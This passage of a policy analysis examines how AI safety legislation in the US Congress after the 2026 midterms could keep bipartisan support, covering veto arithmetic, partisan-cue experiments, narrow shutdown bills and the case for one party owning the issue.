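The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves stronger state laws in place. An earlier draft, which Trahan and Obernolte circulated in June, would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill may have lost its Republican partner because it dropped preemption, as one would expect in a coalition whose members share an aim but disagree about terms. The election had also made Obernolte's support less necessary.

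One Republican's support is little reason to call a bill bipartisan. In the trade experiment, support did not measurably fall when people read that most members of both parties backed the agreement. Voters learn much less from seeing Maloy's name on a bill, and a Republican who hears about the SAFE AI Act from a Democratic senator may never learn that Maloy is on it.

The bill's timetable makes it important why supporters joined the coalition. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, four months before he leaves office. Another president would do nearly all the enforcing, and supporters who had joined mainly to oppose Trump would then have little reason to defend the law.

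### After the Democratic victory

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which AI bills get a vote, removing the obstacle that stopped last summer's bills.

It is less clear that voters gave them a mandate on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. But a voter can call many things a major factor, and someone angry about a nearby data centre may not care about model testing. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide how people voted,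 outside some local races and ballot measures.

Democrats still need Republican votes to pass a law. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If Trump vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. The table uses the highest Democratic totals Hashim thought possible the morning after the election, 56 in the Senate and 261 in the House. It assumes that all of these Democrats vote for the bill.

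| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |

Finding four Republicans is realistic, since Hawley and Kennedy have AI bills of their own. It would be much harder to find eleven senators and 29 representatives willing to defy Trump on a single vote. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" and refuse Democrat-led legislation if his party lost its majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). If he keeps that promise, a bill's party label could matter more than its contents. He might sign a bill with Republican co-sponsors that he would veto as a Democratic one.

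Hashim expects Republicans to be bolder after such a heavy defeat and thinks Trump could sign a law that would have been unthinkable a year ago. But the defeat may also have removed some likely partners. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, from January 2026, 81 percent of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred guardrails on AI, while 8 percent preferred no regulation. Republicans in those districts had a good electoral reason to work with Democrats. A landslide usually defeats members from close seats first, and those who remain tend to worry more about a primary challenge. But Maloy and Moran come from conservative states, and Toscano and Stone found that Trump voters in such states reacted badly to preemption, so Republicans in safe seats may still vote for AI rules.

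Some routes to a law don't require Trump to change his mind. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass every year, and that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition (AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). Using must-pass bills isn't guaranteed to work, since Republican leaders tried it twice for preemption in 2025 and failed. Crises have a better record. Solender pointed out that after the pandemic and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the same Congress passed major bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety.

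### Ways to keep a rule from becoming partisan

One proposal is to rely on messengers who defy expectations of their party, such as a Republican who argues for regulation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea on 1,983 American partisans in September 2025. Each person chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the person.

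The comparison group had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Affective polarization averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Talking to an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced it by 5.3 points, mostly because people felt warmer towards that party. Talking to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own side. Part of the 5.3-point reduction may come from having a polite conversation with an opponent, since a disagreeing chatbot from the other party also reduced polarization, by 3.0 points. The 3.0-point reduction disappeared among people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

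Policy views did not change detectably, and almost all of the effects had gone at least four weeks later. The lack of persuasion matters less for AI rules, because most people in both parties already want safety tests. The coalition needs Republicans to keep that view after they learn that Democrats share it, which Kim and colleagues did not test. The fading is a bigger problem, because a law needs supporters for years, and one speech by Hawley is unlikely to achieve more than a conversation of several turns.

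Lawmakers could also avoid associating a bill with either party, but Dias and Lelkes's experiments suggest that this protects the bill only until someone attaches a label, as Trump tried to do in September. The trade experiment suggests that visible sponsors from both parties should protect it better than naming no sponsors.

Expert voices do less to counter partisanship than one might expect. In Yeung and Xu's experiment, Republicans responded about equally to warnings about China from experts and from the Biden administration, and scientists' warnings did not keep climate change from becoming partisan. But state legislators in both parties ranked academics fairly high as advisers on AI's ethical effects, so experts may be more useful in advising legislative committees than in campaign advertisements.

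Narrow rules have attracted partners from both parties, as in two bills Giella describes. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let senior officials step in if a system was causing harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler, would have a federal agency write standards for identifying and monitoring AI agents. A shutdown rule is also easy to understand, so party cues should matter less. Off switches were popular in both parties.

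Kennedy's shutdown bill was narrow and still failed, though, and the broad SAFE AI Act kept its Republican supporter. A narrow rule may also miss the danger. Bill Gates argued that mandatory monitoring would be more useful than a shutdown mechanism, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off. Narrowness probably does more to reduce opposition from business. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a draft that covered developers of the most powerful models but left out most companies that only use AI, so far fewer firms have a reason to lobby against it.

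Campaigners can also attack technology companies instead of a party, as the signatories of the September letter did. Distrust of these companies is common in both parties, so attacking them should lose fewer Republicans than attacking Trump. But companies can change position too. If an AI company accepts outside auditors under Trump's accord, or offers Congress a mild bill of its own, less committed members of the coalition have a reason to declare victory. Anthropic is an awkward target because some advocates of regulation see it as an ally and others now see it as an obstacle.

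### The case for letting one party own the issue

Some Democrats want voters to associate AI safety with their party rather than with both parties. In a letter of 19 November to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, listed AI safety as one of three priorities for a "two-year audition" before the presidential election (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI, partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". But Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, replied by promising to move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate and set up a bipartisan joint committee, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

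Hickenlooper's approach has precedent, since large policy changes often come from a party that campaigned on them, won and used its majority. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 passed without a Republican vote and survived a repeal attempt in 2017. Waiting for bipartisan agreement can also delay legislation indefinitely. Chuck Schumer sought bipartisan support for AI legislation in 2023, when he was majority leader, and no comprehensive law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg blame his decision to do much of the work behind closed doors, but an advocate of party ownership could just as well blame the search for consensus.

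Anger at an opponent also motivates people to act. Hostility to the other party was the best predictor of loyal voting in Abramowitz and Webster's research, while none of Battiston and colleagues' messages from a politician without a party clearly made people more willing to sign a petition. A movement that refuses to name an opponent may win the agreement of millions of people but get few of them to call their senators.

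The Michigan Senate race shows the appeal and the drawback of this strategy. Abdul El-Sayed, who had tied Mike Rogers to Trump's views on AI, won. Supporters of regulation gained a senator who wants an independent AI agency, but they lost the chance to have a Republican senator who wanted to slow AI development and whose vote might have persuaded others. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so the result doesn't show that the attack worked.

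The comparison with health care is weak because Democrats had more power then. They had 60 senators when the Senate passed its health bill in December 2009, and a president who wanted to sign it. In 2027 they will have at most 56 senators and face a president who has promised vetoes. Budget reconciliation would let them avoid the filibuster and pass a bill with a simple majority, but it is for taxes and spending, so rules on testing AI models would probably not qualify. A strategy of party ownership would therefore be more likely to produce a law in 2029, under a Democratic president, than before, which is too late for someone who expects dangerous AI within two years.

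Laws that one party passes alone don't always last, either. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans cut back many of its clean energy tax credits. An AI safety law would be better protected, because its opponents would probably need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and repeal it. But under the SAFE AI Act the government sets the safety standards, so a hostile administration could weaken them or leave the evaluators' posts empty even if the law stayed in place.

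Republicans may compete with Democrats for voters who are worried about AI. Hashim and colleagues summarize articles that two of the lawmakers behind the cross-party bills published in Transformer in December. Moran argued that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for. If both parties compete for these voters, each has a motive to support some form of oversight, even if they dislike each other.
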